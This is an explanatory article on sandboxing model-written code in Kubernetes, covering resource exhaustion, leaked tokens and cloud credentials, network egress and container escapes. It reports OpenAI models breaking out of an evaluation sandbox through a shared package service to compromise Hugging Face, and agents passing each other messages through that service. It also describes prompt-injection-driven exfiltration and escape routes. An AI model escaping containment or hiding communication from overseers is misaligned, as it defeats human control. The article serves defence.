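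In another test, all runs in a burst succeeded even though their memory peaks added up to 8.6 times the machine's memory. Many of those runs were waiting their turn, so the demand for memory at any one moment was lower than that total. The system failed in some runs when Zhang and colleagues made both the yellow and red zones very small, because sandboxes could then outgrow the remaining memory before the controller reacted.

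Zhang and colleagues also ran their tasks in Firecracker microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own kernel. Without memory control, only 20 to 70 percent of attempts succeeded, while all succeeded under TenonAgent. A stronger security boundary evidently doesn't prevent sandboxes from competing for memory.

On one batch, TenonAgent was 37 times as fast as AgentCgroup, which took 293.4 minutes. Zhang and colleagues chose AgentCgroup's settings, including a fixed threshold of 400 MB for low-priority work. Commands that needed more spent most of their time waiting while the kernel tried to reclaim memory. The result shows how much a poorly chosen threshold can slow commands down, but it may understate how fast AgentCgroup could be with a better one.

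Neither system defends against hostile code. AgentCgroup relies partly on agents to declare their resource needs, and TenonAgent's predictor was trained on ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues also state that their growth estimates do not prove that a sandbox will stay within the remaining memory.

### Processor time

An endless loop can keep one processor fully busy, and a program that starts many threads can do the same to every processor on the node. Other workloads then wait longer to run, so a database on that node responds more slowly. The kubelet doesn't evict pods for using too much processor time.

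Processor requests give good protection here because the kernel uses them as weights when processors are scarce. Suppose the database requests 8 processors on a 16-processor node and the forty sandboxes request 0.1 each, or 4 in total. If everything runs at full speed, the database gets about two-thirds of the node, which is more than it requested. Without a request, it would get only a very small share. Limits also help, and an operator can configure a node to give certain Guaranteed pods dedicated processors.

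These settings divide only processor time. Programs on different processors still share the connection to memory and usually part of the cache. A script that scans large amounts of data can slow other programs by overusing either one, even if it stays within its processor-time limit. Kubernetes has no standard resource type for either.

### Process numbers

Linux gives each process and thread a number from a limited supply. A faulty script may start a helper process for every row of a spreadsheet and never stop them. A fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself, does the same much faster. Kubernetes' *Process ID Limits And Reservations* warns that code can easily use up this supply without reaching any other limit.

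The node's own software may be affected first. The kubelet, the container runtime and kube-proxy, which directs network traffic to the right pods, all need to start processes or threads. If they can't, the programs that should bring the node back under control may stop working. *WRCP platform responsiveness degrades or reboot loop when app pods trigger*, a fix by the developer egoncalv for a commercial Kubernetes platform, describes how a fork bomb in an application pod made the platform sluggish or caused it to reboot repeatedly.

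Some Kubernetes users were running out of process numbers before language models wrote much code. Kubernetes (2019) introduced a cap in response and notes that runaway processes occur particularly in clusters used for testing. The setting, podPidsLimit, applies to every pod on a node. OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, sets it to 4,096 by default, according to OpenShift's *rosa configuring pid limits*. Standard Kubernetes leaves the limit to the cluster operator.

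Operators can also reserve process IDs for the node's own software, because the pods' combined limits may exceed the number available on the node. If process IDs still run short, the kubelet evicts pods by priority alone, since pods can't set resource requests for process IDs. When pods have equal priority, the kubelet may evict one with normal usage before the one that caused the shortage.

### Disk space

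A script can fill a disk with downloads, temporary files or an error message that it prints millions of times. Pods on a node often share one disk, which also holds their logs and the images that containers start from. When the disk fills up, other programs can no longer save data, and new containers may fail to start.

Kubernetes also has requests and limits for this space, which it calls ephemeral storage, but the kernel doesn't enforce them the way it enforces memory limits. Kubernetes' *KEP-361*, the proposal that introduced the feature, explains that control groups had no way to limit disk usage, so Kubernetes evicts pods that use too much. By default, the kubelet regularly scans each pod's files and adds up their sizes. Kubernetes' *KEP-1029* describes this as slow and possible to fool. For example, files that a program has deleted but still holds open take up space without appearing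 in the total. A pod can also write a lot between scans. *KEP-1029* proposes having the file system keep count instead.

If the kubelet isn't measuring disk use, it never evicts a pod for exceeding its own disk limit. The node's disk fills until the kubelet detects a shortage, usually when less than 10 percent of the main disk is free. The kubelet first deletes dead containers and unused images, then begins to evict pods. According to the Kubernetes documentation, these may include pods that didn't cause the shortage.

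Evicting a pod that uses too much disk space may not help immediately. In a test described in *When Ephemeral Storage in Kubernetes isn`t so Ephemeral*, the-gigi (2025) had a container fill its allowance of about 7 GiB, and the kubelet evicted its pod. The space still counted as used for another five minutes. On a 20 GiB disk, three such pods in quick succession could leave no room for a fourth. The author bought a larger disk, for about $2 a month per node.

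A disk can also run out of inodes, the records a file system keeps for each file. A script that creates millions of tiny files may use them up while plenty of space remains. Pods can't request inodes either, so the kubelet again evicts pods by priority.

### Disk bandwidth

A disk can read and write only a limited amount of data per second, even when it has plenty of free space. A script that stores nothing can still slow down a database on the same disk by repeatedly searching a large directory. Linux control groups can cap a container's reads and writes, but Kubernetes' built-in resource types don't include disk bandwidth. An operator has to set such a cap through other tools or give the database its own disk.

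Starting and deleting sandboxes also takes disk bandwidth. Zhang and colleagues got the best results when they allowed only two of these operations at a time. Allowing more slowed the whole batch and eventually caused sandboxes to time out. Memory shortages add to the disk load because the kernel drops cached files that programs soon need to read again. A slow disk may therefore be caused by a lack of memory.

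### Network connections

A script that opens a new database connection for each row without closing it can use up all the connections the database accepts. The payment service then can't connect, even if it runs on a different node. Kubernetes has no setting to limit database connections. The database can cap them per account, but the script in the data-analysis assistant uses the assistant's account, so once the script reached the cap, the assistant couldn't open new connections either.

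In the usual setup, the pods on a node share a table that the kernel uses to track current connections and direct traffic between pods and services. If one pod fills the table, the kernel starts dropping new connections from the others. An operator can enlarge the table, but a pod's resource settings don't give the pod a fixed share of it. Some network plugins can limit a pod's bandwidth, but this does little to stop a script that opens many connections and sends almost no data over them.

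### The kernel's locks and caches

All ordinary containers on a node also share the kernel's internal data. When two processes need to change the same part of it, one takes a lock and the other waits. A script that rapidly creates and deletes files or starts short-lived processes makes the kernel take some of these locks repeatedly. Programs in other containers may then wait for system calls that normally finish almost instantly. A CPU limit on the script reduces how often this happens, but no Kubernetes setting limits how long a container's system calls may hold a lock.

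A script that reads a lot of data from the local disk can also make a node appear short of memory, which can cause the kubelet to evict pods. The kernel keeps recently read files in memory and can usually drop them when a program needs the space, but the kubelet counts the most actively used of these files as memory that can't be freed. The Kubernetes documentation recommends setting equal memory requests and limits for containers that read and write heavily.

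Kernel defects can make the contention worse. In kernels before 5.9, slowing a container that used too much memory could trigger an endless cycle in which the program took memory as fast as the kernel reclaimed it, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-2570*. Since version 1.36, the kubelet logs a warning when Memory QoS is on with one of these kernels, but it doesn't disable the feature. Giving each sandbox its own kernel removes most of this contention from the shared kernel, though code inside a virtual machine can sometimes still crash the host.

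## What can the code reach without breaking out of its container?

A script can use the access its pod already has to do a lot of damage without escaping its container. This is also true of scripts written by people, and Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) argues that AI agents mostly amplify familiar cloud risks, such as misconfiguration and weak identity controls.

Kubernetes grants much of this access to whole pods. A network rule, for example, applies to a pod, so it can't allow a connection from the assistant and block the same one from a script running in the same pod. The first remedy is to run scripts in a separate pod, as the Amazon system does. But a new pod also starts with a Kubernetes credential and an open network unless the operator changes the defaults.

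### Files and environment variables

Environment variables are named values that a program normally passes to any program it starts, so the script gets its own copy of the assistant's database password. It can print the password, save it or send it elsewhere.

Attackers look for cloud credentials in environment variables. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied break-ins that used React2Shell, a flaw in web application software that became public in December 2025. Attacks on cloud services began within two days. In several cases, the attackers ran commands inside a container, collected cloud credentials from environment variables and used them to get into the victim's cloud account. A model's script already runs inside a container, so it doesn't need a software flaw to start running commands there.

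A stolen key may keep working long after the sandbox is gone. Datadog (2025) found access keys more than a year old on 59 percent of AWS user accounts, 55 percent of Google Cloud service accounts and 40 percent of applications in Microsoft's identity system. These figures cover cloud accounts in general and don't measure how many keys a script could reach.

A sandbox is safest when it holds no secrets. The assistant can query the database itself and copy into the script's pod only the necessary rows and the spreadsheet of the customer who asked the question. If the script must call a service that requires a key, a proxy outside the sandbox can add the key to the request.

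### The service account token

Kubernetes gives every pod an identity called a service account. If nobody chooses one, the pod gets the account named "default", and the kubelet puts a token for it in a file inside the container, according to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*. Any program that can read the file can present the token to the API server, the part of the control plane that people and programs use to inspect and change the cluster.

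The token's permissions depend on the cluster's rules. Under Kubernetes' standard role-based permissions, the default account can do very little, and the danger comes from permissions that operators add. If the assistant starts a new pod for each customer's scripts, it needs permission to create pods, and a hurried operator might give it broad rights over the whole cluster. A script that read the assistant's token could then list the passwords stored in Kubernetes or start a new pod configured to access a node.

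Unit 42 investigated a break-in of this kind at a cryptocurrency exchange in mid-2025 and linked it to a North Korean state group. The attackers took over a developer's workstation and used the developer's access to start a pod that exposed its service account token. The token belonged to a management account with broad permissions, so the attackers could use it to read stored secrets and plant a backdoor in a production pod. From there they reached the exchange's financial systems and stole millions. Unit 42 does not mention a container escape in its account of the attack.

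Unit 42 also saw signs of possible token theft in 22 percent of cloud environments in 2025. Some of those alerts were presumably harmless, and Palo Alto Networks sells tools for dealing with them. However, the figure counts only suspected attacks. Kubernetes mounts the token by default, so the share of clusters where a script could read a token may well be higher.

Setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` on a pod or service account stops the kubelet from mounting the token. The pod's setting takes precedence if the two differ. A pod that only runs scripts doesn't need the token. Pods that do need one should have their own service account with few permissions. Podala Narasimha suggests starting with read-only access within one namespace. Agents should not be able to read secrets, run commands in other pods, issue tokens or change permissions, because each of these permissions can be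 used directly to gain more access. The same paper proposes a monitor that kills any sandbox process that tries to open the token's usual location, in case somebody forgets the setting.

These tokens expire, and Kubernetes revokes them about a minute after a pod's deletion takes effect, so deleting a sandbox limits how long a stolen token works. But operators can still create tokens that never expire.

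### The cloud metadata address

A node that is a cloud provider's virtual machine can request information about itself at a fixed network address. On AWS, this information includes the machine's name and image. Datadog Security Labs explains that it also includes the credentials for the machine's role, which is the set of permissions the machine has in the cloud account.

Only the node needs this service, but a pod's traffic leaves through the node, so a script in the pod may be able to reach the service too. The script would then have the node's cloud permissions without leaving its container. Depending on those permissions, it might be able to read the company's stored files or download its private container images.

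AWS has a stricter version of the metadata service, IMDSv2, which requires a program to obtain a session token first. This mainly stops attacks in which an outsider tricks a web server into requesting the metadata. A script that can make any request can also request the token. IMDSv2's hop limit gives better protection against scripts. By default, AWS sends the token in a packet that can't travel beyond the first network hop, according to Datadog Security Labs. A pod with its own network namespace is usually one hop further away than the node, so the token doesn't reach it unless an operator has raised the limit. Pods that use the node's network directly don't have this protection.

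AWS customers were slow to require IMDSv2. Datadog's 2024 *State of Cloud Security* found that 32 percent of virtual machines enforced it that year, up from 21 percent in 2023. Today's share is probably higher. Azure and Google Cloud enforce comparable protection by default, according to the same report.

An operator can block the metadata address in the sandbox's network rules. A rule that lets a pod reach "any address" may include the metadata address, so the rule needs an explicit exception. Giving the node's role as few permissions as possible also helps. All three large cloud providers can issue short-lived credentials to individual service accounts, so a pod that needs cloud storage can have its own access, and the node's role doesn't need any.

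### Other pods

Pods can all connect to each other by default, so a script could try to reach the database, the payment service's internal pages, or a forgotten test server with no password.

*Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) reports a serious example in Concourse, a program that builds and tests software. Only Concourse's main server should have been able to reach its control channels to the worker machines, but other pods could reach them too. From elsewhere in the cluster, the researchers could start containers of their choice and edit running jobs.

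Kubernetes' built-in tool for restricting connections is the network policy, which selects pods by their labels and lists the connections they may make (egress) or accept (ingress). Once an egress policy applies to a pod, the pod can make only the connections that some policy lists, according to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*. Further policies can only permit more connections, so operators usually start with a policy that covers every pod in a namespace and permits nothing, then add exceptions.

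A connection between two pods must be allowed at both ends. If the database accepts connections only from the payment service and the assistant, a script in a separate sandbox can't connect to it, even if the sandbox's outgoing traffic is unrestricted. A script inside the assistant's own pod still could, because the database accepts connections from that pod.

Kubernetes relies on the cluster's network plug-in to enforce network policies. If the plug-in doesn't support them, Kubernetes still accepts a policy, but the policy has no effect. A guide on ahmet.im names Calico as a plug-in that enforces them, and Cilium does too. The large cloud providers' Kubernetes services also offer plug-ins that enforce them, though an operator should check that the feature is on.

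Network policies leave gaps even with a suitable plug-in. A policy can't stop a pod from communicating with its own node, so programs that accept connections on the node need their own protection. A sandbox may start unprotected if it is created before the plug-in has processed a new policy, so the policy should be in place first. Kubernetes also has no built-in way to log the connections that a policy blocks, which makes attempts to connect harder to notice.

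Bufalino and colleagues found that 241 of 287 open-source applications packaged for Kubernetes, or 84 percent, had no active network policies. Only 2 of the 46 packages that organisations had made for their own use lacked active policies, compared with nearly all of those meant for others to reuse. When the researchers switched on the policies in about 100 applications that included them, 18 still left unwanted connections open. They tested each application with its default settings in an empty cluster. Operators may add their own policies, so the share of live clusters without any is probably lower than 84 percent.

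### Services with names and changing addresses

Suppose a sandbox should be able to contact only one outside service, such as the company's mapping provider. A standard network policy can identify the provider only by IP address, not by name. Large services often change addresses, so a rule that used to work may suddenly block the provider. One address can also serve many unrelated websites, so a rule that allows the provider can allow those sites too.

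Some plug-ins therefore accept rules based on domain names. Podala Narasimha lists three options: Cilium, a paid add-on for Microsoft's Kubernetes service, and a feature of Google's. According to the same source, the standard plug-in on Amazon's service doesn't match names, so operators there need Cilium or a proxy. Availability varies by region and version. Google's feature handles at most 50 addresses per name, and Microsoft warns of possible slowdowns above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod. Rules based on names typically track which addresses a name currently points to, so they keep up with changes, but two websites that share an address may still be hard to tell apart.

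Programs find these addresses through DNS, which translates names into numbers. A policy that denies all egress also blocks DNS, so operators often allow DNS again to keep programs working. But DNS requests can carry data out of a sandbox. VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* reports that the security company BeyondTrust found this weakness in an AWS service for running agents' code. The service's "sandbox" mode had seemed to isolate code from the network. Podala Narasimha's example policy for agent pods permits DNS requests for any name, so it would also leave this path open. A sandbox that needs no network connections should not have DNS access either.

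### The internet and inspecting proxies

A pod can normally connect to the internet, so a harmful script could upload a customer's spreadsheet, download malware or attack somebody else's computers from the company's IP address. Vercel, a cloud company, also allows unrestricted internet access from its commercial sandboxes unless the customer chooses a stricter mode.

Podala Narasimha recommends that sandboxes have no access to outside addresses. This suits the data-analysis assistant, whose scripts mostly need a spreadsheet and a few common packages that the operator can install in advance. It is less practical for a coding agent that has to download a repository and the packages it requires. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, suggests letting the sandbox reach the package registry during a trusted setup phase, then removing that access before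 any generated code runs. This only works if the operator knows in advance which packages the agent will need.

For tasks that need outside access, an inspecting proxy gives finer control. Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary filter can identify the server a program contacts but not read what it sends. The operator adds the proxy's certificate to the sandbox's list of trusted certificates. The script's requests then go to the proxy, which decrypts them and checks their destination and content. It forwards acceptable requests to the real server over a second encrypted connection.

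The proxy can also add a password or key at this point, so the script can use a service without seeing the credential. Cloudflare (2026) introduced such a system for its sandboxes in April, with a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and a private key that stays outside the sandbox. Vercel's system is similar but decrypts only the connections that the customer selects. In both systems, the script can still misuse the service while it runs, by making any request that the proxy permits. The credential therefore needs narrow permissions even though the script can't copy it.

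Even if the cluster allows connections only to a list of approved sites, code could send data out through one of them. Cloudflare's example list includes GitHub and the npm registry, where anyone, including an attacker, can open an account. A proxy can reduce this risk by allowing downloads but not uploads, or by allowing access to only one repository.

The proxy itself can have flaws. In October 2026, the security startup AIR reported that code in Vercel's sandbox could leak data past the network filter by causing an approved server to pass it to an unapproved one. The sandbox never contacted the unapproved server directly, so its traffic looked normal. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that AIR had found no evidence of real attacks but couldn't rule them out, and that Vercel did not yet have a fix. Tuttle had warned on Vercel's website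 two months earlier that a trusted service could become a relay.

### Shared internal services

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet.

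An internal package service is common and usually sensible, because sandboxes then don't have to contact public registries. But code in a sandbox that can reach the service can also try to exploit it. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concludes that blocking direct internet access isn't enough if code can get out indirectly through shared services, cloud infrastructure or private network links. Many sandboxes also used the same credential for the package service, and OpenAI has since removed that credential from new workloads. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that the whole escalation ran through one shared service with broader access than it needed.

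For the data-analysis assistant, the operator could set up a package service that holds only approved packages and has no internet connection. A separate program, which the sandboxes can't contact, would fetch new packages and add them to the service. Databases, caches and log collectors that several sandboxes share need similar scrutiny.

OpenAI also decided to protect each security goal with several independent controls. It now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines with two layers of network restrictions, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure, and it is adding controls to keep workloads from changing their own network boundaries. The layers have to be independent for this to help much. If two independent layers each miss 1 attack in 100, both miss only 1 in 10,000. But if both layers allow traffic to the same package service, an attack through that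 service gets past both.

Monitoring can limit the damage when other controls fail, if somebody acts on it. A security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, two weeks before the breach at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the activity to agents in an evaluation, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and it is building tools to stop whole groups of evaluations quickly. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though it made that judgement afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

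OpenAI's report also warns that several unrelated changes can together open a gap, so a company needs to test its restrictions repeatedly. A smaller operator can do this too, by regularly running a harmless test script in an ordinary sandbox. The script would raise an alarm if it could find a token or reach the metadata address, the database or an outside website.

The models in this incident were unusually capable and ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. A buggy script won't discover unknown flaws in a package service. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to be similarly capable soon, so an operator can't assume that sandboxed code is unable to find such flaws.

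### Why a stronger kernel boundary doesn't close these paths

gVisor and virtual machines make it harder for code to attack the node's kernel. A script that uploads a spreadsheet doesn't attack the kernel. It opens a file and sends data over the network, as millions of legitimate programs do. Kubernetes also provides a pod with its environment variables, token and network address whether the pod runs in an ordinary container, under gVisor or in a virtual machine. In Tuttle's words, isolation without egress control "contains the process, not its consequences".

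The AWS service in which BeyondTrust found the DNS weakness runs code in microVMs. According to VPNCentral, the security company Sonrai had reported in September 2025 that code in these sandboxes could also get the credentials of their cloud role through the metadata service. The code did not have to break out of the virtual machine in either case. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, who advises customers with critical data to switch to the service's private-network mode, filter DNS requests and reduce the permissions of each sandbox's role.

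The kernel boundary does help keep network controls in place. A network plug-in or firewall usually runs on the node, outside the sandbox, so code that took control of the node might be able to switch it off.

### Keeping three conditions apart

The "Agents Rule of Two" applies to all these paths. Under this rule, no single session should combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive access, and the ability to send information out or change other systems. Kubernetes can help enforce it because an operator controls each condition separately. The agent's tools determine what it reads, permissions and the placement of secrets determine what it can access, and network policy determines where it can send data.

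The data-analysis assistant has to accept untrusted input, since customers upload files from anywhere. But the pod that runs its scripts needs only one customer's spreadsheet and a channel through which the assistant sends scripts and receives results. It would hold no token or passwords and have no other network access. A hidden instruction in a price list could still produce a wrong answer, but the script couldn't open other customers' files or upload anything.

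Some agents need all three. A maintenance agent, for example, may have to read logs that an attacker can write to, see confidential settings and restart programs. Podala Narasimha recommends splitting this work between two agents in separate pods. One reads the logs but cannot change anything. The other receives only a structured summary and can propose changes, and a person approves disruptive actions. This slows the work down, and people who have to approve many requests may stop reading them carefully.

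The rule also assumes that sessions are separate. If an agent keeps notes between sessions, an instruction planted in one session can take effect in another that has more access. Shared storage or a shared package service can connect sessions in the same way. Agents in separate OpenAI runs left each other messages through a shared package service. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends separate long-term memory for each tenant and agent, with a record of where every entry came from.

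If the model runs at an outside provider, the assistant has to send the provider the question and the script's output, so any private data in that output leaves the cluster. Network rules can't block this connection without disabling the assistant. The company can only limit what goes into the model's input and agree on how the provider handles the data.

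## How can code get from a container to the node, and what does it gain there?

Container escapes, in which code gains access to the node outside its container, have three main causes: pod settings that already give the pod control of the node, flaws in the software that starts containers, and flaws in the kernel. An operator can rule out the first cause by checking pods' settings, but can only patch a flaw after somebody has found it.

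### Why a shared kernel makes escape possible

The kernel keeps a record of each process's user, privileges and namespaces, and checks it to decide whether to allow the process's system calls. These records are in the kernel's own memory, which programs normally can't change. But a flaw in the kernel may let a program change its record to gain root privileges and leave its namespaces. The kernel then uses the altered record for later checks. Because the other containers on the node use the same kernel, the program can then control them and the node's own programs.

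Some escapes use files in /proc and /sys rather than the kernel's memory. A few of these files control settings for the whole node, and a program that can write to them may be able to crash the node or run commands on it with full privileges. Container software therefore hides these files or makes them read-only, and a mistake in doing so can be enough to allow an escape.

### Configuration that gives away the node

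Kubernetes lets an operator run a container in privileged mode, which gives it nearly all of root's powers and access to the node's devices, and removes most of the usual restrictions. Code running as root in such a container can open the node's disk directly. Binnie (2026) writes in *Leaky Container* that using this mode could be considered "either incompetent or complacent". That criticism is fair for a pod that runs a model's scripts, but too harsh for network plug-ins and storage drivers, some of which need privileged mode to work.

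A pod can also mount files from the node. A log collector, for example, needs to read the logs that other pods write there. The danger depends on which directory the operator mounts and whether the pod can write to it. A script can take over the node if it can change files that the node's own programs rely on. Even a read-only mount may expose passwords and keys.

The container runtime receives its commands through a socket, a special file that programs on the same machine use to communicate. Some build and test systems mount this socket inside a container so that jobs can start their own containers, which Binnie describes as a common insecure configuration. Any program that can use the socket can start a privileged container, so access to it is effectively root access to the node. An operator might make this mistake with a coding agent, since many repositories include instructions for building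 a container image and the agent will try to run them. Image builders that don't need the socket are safer.

These settings are dangerous even when the software has no flaws, so patching doesn't help. Kubernetes can refuse to create pods that have them, but operators have to turn this check on. With the check on, even a script that has permission to create pods can't create one with these settings. The check applies only to new pods, so operators need to look separately for unsafe pods that are already running.

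### Flaws in the software that starts containers

The container runtime usually passes the last steps of starting a container to a smaller program called runc. Runc runs as root on the node because it has to create the namespaces, set up the container's files and then remove most of the container's privileges. While doing this, it handles files that an attacker may have prepared. If runc uses one of them without checking it properly, the attacker can use runc's root privileges to attack the node.

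In November 2025, runc's developers published three flaws of this kind. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, explains that each could lead to a complete escape. The first two let an attacker swap a file while runc was setting up the container, so that runc gave the container write access to a node setting that runc should have hidden. The third let an attacker redirect runc's writes, so that runc could fail to apply a security label to the container or change a node setting.

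The first and third flaws affected every known version of runc, and the second affected every version since an early test release of 1.0. Sarai rates the severity of each at 7.3 out of 10 on the standard scale, but notes that the score would probably be much higher for Docker or Kubernetes. Red Hat rated its update for the three flaws at 8.2, according to *RHSA-2025:20957* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities. Similar flaws affected crun and youki, two alternatives to runc.

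The developers told software vendors about the flaws on October 16 and released fixed versions on November 5. Ubuntu's fix, *USN-7851-1* (2025), is dated November 4, and Red Hat's followed on November 12. Ubuntu's update introduced a bug in two of its runc packages, which *USN-7851-2* (2025) corrected on November 24. Some vendors also found that containers occasionally failed to start with the early patches. Sarai put the failure rate at about 3 percent at worst, in a test designed to provoke the problem, and the public release included a remedy. Such problems make operators reluctant to install security updates on the first day.

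To exploit these flaws, an attacker had to start a container with specially chosen mounts, so Sarai considers operators safe if they don't run images from unknown or unverified sources. A script in the data-analysis assistant could not have exploited them, because it runs in an image that the company built. A coding agent that builds images from other people's repositories is more exposed, because the build instructions can also contain such mounts. A training platform that uses thousands of third-party images is also more exposed.

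The third flaw was a more sophisticated version of one from 2019. Sarai writes that the developers knew their earlier fix was limited and were working on a more thorough one when other researchers reported the problem. Nvidia had similar trouble with its Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. It patched a serious escape flaw in September 2024, but a patch proved incomplete, according to iThome's *容器逃逸*, a Taiwanese news page on container escapes. Researchers found another flaw in runc in 2024, with a severity of 8.6, and Binnie says runc's developers quickly patched it.

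Updating runc is fairly easy. It runs mainly when a container starts, so new containers use the fixed version immediately, without a node restart.

### Flaws in the kernel

A kernel flaw is a bigger problem for sandboxes because a script can often exploit it from inside an ordinary container, even if the container's image is harmless. Several such flaws became public in 2026.

SCTPhantom is a flaw in the Linux kernel's support for SCTP, a network protocol that can use several network paths for one connection. It was disclosed in August but had been in Linux since 2008. *18 лет в ядре Linux* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the kernel could delete its record of a path but continue to use the memory where the record had been. An attacker could put other data there and gain root access on the node. Tencent's security researchers, who found the flaw, rated it 8.5 out of 10.

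The researchers escaped in six of eight attempts from a container that had the standard system-call filter and lacked two of root's most important administrative powers. Eight attempts are too few to establish an exact success rate, but an attacker may not need a high one. If each attempt had a 75 percent chance of success and a failure did not crash the node, the chance that at least one of two independent attempts would succeed is about 94 percent.

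The practical risk varied between systems. The researchers demonstrated attacks on Debian 13, Ubuntu 24.04 and members of the Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 family. But on Red Hat's systems, the SCTP module is in an optional package that also stops ordinary users from causing the module to load. Openwall (2026), a security project that runs a mailing list for such disclosures, concludes that these systems are exposed in practice only if they use SCTP. Most don't use it, and an administrator can remove the risk by disabling the module.

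The Linux developers had fixed the flaw before Tencent published its details on August 6. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64564* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates from August 4. But most companies get their kernel from a Linux distribution, which has to adapt and test the fix first. Red Hat had not yet published an advisory when OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, warned its members on August 6. Wu (2026), in *[SRU][RNJ][PATCH v2 0/1] CVE-2026-64564*, shows that an engineer at Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, was still submitting a version of the patch for review on September 4.

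A second flaw was harder to avoid because it was in Unix sockets. Many ordinary programs use these sockets, so Docker and Kubernetes allow them in their standard system-call filters. When the kernel cleaned up unused sockets, it could free part of a group while keeping a pointer to the freed part. According to The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026), the security company DepthFirst used this flaw to escape from a container and become root on the node.

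This flaw was only about two years old. It first appeared in Linux 6.10, and updates carried it into the older 6.1 and 6.6 versions. OSV's *CVE-2026-80521* (2026) rates its severity at 7.8 and links to notices from Debian, SUSE, Red Hat and others, so the problem was not limited to Ubuntu.

DepthFirst reported the flaw on August 5, and Linux developers published a fix the next day. On September 22, DepthFirst released working attack code for Ubuntu 26.04. As of September 23, 48 days after the original fix, Ubuntu had not released a fix for that version or for the affected kernels of 24.04 and 22.04. Neither Ubuntu nor DepthFirst had published a temporary workaround. No attacks had been confirmed by then, but for weeks anyone could have studied the fix to work out what it repaired.

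An old flaw can also become a current threat. GCVE (2022), another vulnerability database, published its record of CVE-2022-0492 in March 2022. The original version of control groups has a feature that lets the kernel start a program automatically. The flaw is that the kernel didn't properly check who was allowed to configure this feature, so code in some containers could use it to escape. The security company Field Effect rates the flaw's severity at 7.8.

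Linux developers fixed that flaw in 2022. On June 2, 2026, more than four years later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. GCVE lists June 5 as the deadline for patching. iThome reports that the security company Kaspersky had previously warned of the flaw's use in supply-chain attacks, in which attackers tamper with software that other companies install. Field Effect notes that a kernel's version number doesn't reliably show whether it is safe, because distributions often add fixes to old kernels without moving to a newer version. Operators have to check the distribution's own notices.

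Red Hat (2026) describes another kernel flaw from the same year, which CISA also lists as exploited. It allowed an ordinary process to corrupt the kernel's shared copies of files, and a 732-byte Python script could exploit it every time. Ubuntu's notice *USN-8569-1* lists six more CVE numbers for flaws that might let an attacker escape from a container.

### How long a node stays exposed

The socket flaw remained open on Ubuntu for at least 48 days. If a cluster faces three serious kernel flaws a year and each stays open that long, without overlap, its nodes are exposed for 144 days, or about 40 percent of the year. This estimate excludes the time before a public fix exists. SCTPhantom, for example, was in the kernel for 18 years, and nobody knows how many people found it during that time.

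The real figure for a particular cluster could be much lower, because some flaws affect features that the nodes don't use and some distributions release fixes within days. It could also be higher, since a new kernel normally takes effect only when a node restarts. Before restarting a node, the operator has to move its pods elsewhere, which is inconvenient for a database and may interrupt an agent's work. Restarting nodes only once a month adds an average of about 15 days to each period.

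AI tools are now finding many of these flaws. Tencent used several AI agents to find SCTPhantom and develop the attack, and DepthFirst used a model it had trained to detect vulnerabilities. The Linux developers told DepthFirst that a researcher at OpenAI had independently reported the same socket flaw. When two groups find the same flaw at about the same time, an attacker with similar tools could plausibly find it too. In the long run, these tools should help defenders remove old flaws, but as long as distributions take weeks to release fixes, each discovery also creates a period of risk.

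### What an attacker gets from each pod

Suppose the company with the data-analysis assistant follows the earlier advice and runs each customer's scripts in a separate pod with no token, passwords or network access. A hidden instruction in a price list then leads the model to write a script that exploits a kernel flaw. The script gains root on the node, where none of the pod's restrictions apply.

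The database pod stores its files on a disk that the node has mounted. The attacker can copy, change or delete these files without the database's password and without making a connection that the database could log or refuse. Disk encryption doesn't prevent this, because the node decrypts the data for the database to use. Data is safer if the application encrypts it before storing it and keeps the key on another machine.

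The payment service may store little on disk, but its memory contains the data it is processing, such as customers' payment details, and the key it uses to contact its payment provider. An attacker with root on the node can read the memory of every process there. The attacker could then use the key from a different computer, even after the company had deleted the pod, until somebody cancelled the key.

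In the assistant's own pod, the attacker finds the other customers' spreadsheets, the conversations in progress, the database password and the key for the model provider. If the assistant has permission to create pods, its service account token is there too. Moving the scripts out of this pod protects them all from an ordinary script, but not from one that has escaped to the same node.

The attacker can also get into pods that run other customers' scripts, read their spreadsheets and change their results. A customer could receive a false sales figure with no sign that anything was wrong. On DeepSeek's densely packed nodes, a single escape could affect thousands of sandboxes. Most of these contain training tasks, so the loss of privacy would be small, but an attacker could corrupt the scores that training relies on.

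Nodes usually also run a few pods that belong to the cluster itself, such as a network plug-in and a log collector. The attacker can use these pods' tokens, read the collected logs, and switch off the node's network rules, including those that blocked the script's internet access.

If the company had put the database on a different node, the attacker could not have read the database's files directly. The attacker could still have queried the database using the assistant's password and network connection, but the database could have limited what the assistant's account was allowed to read and logged unusual queries.

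### From one node to the whole cluster

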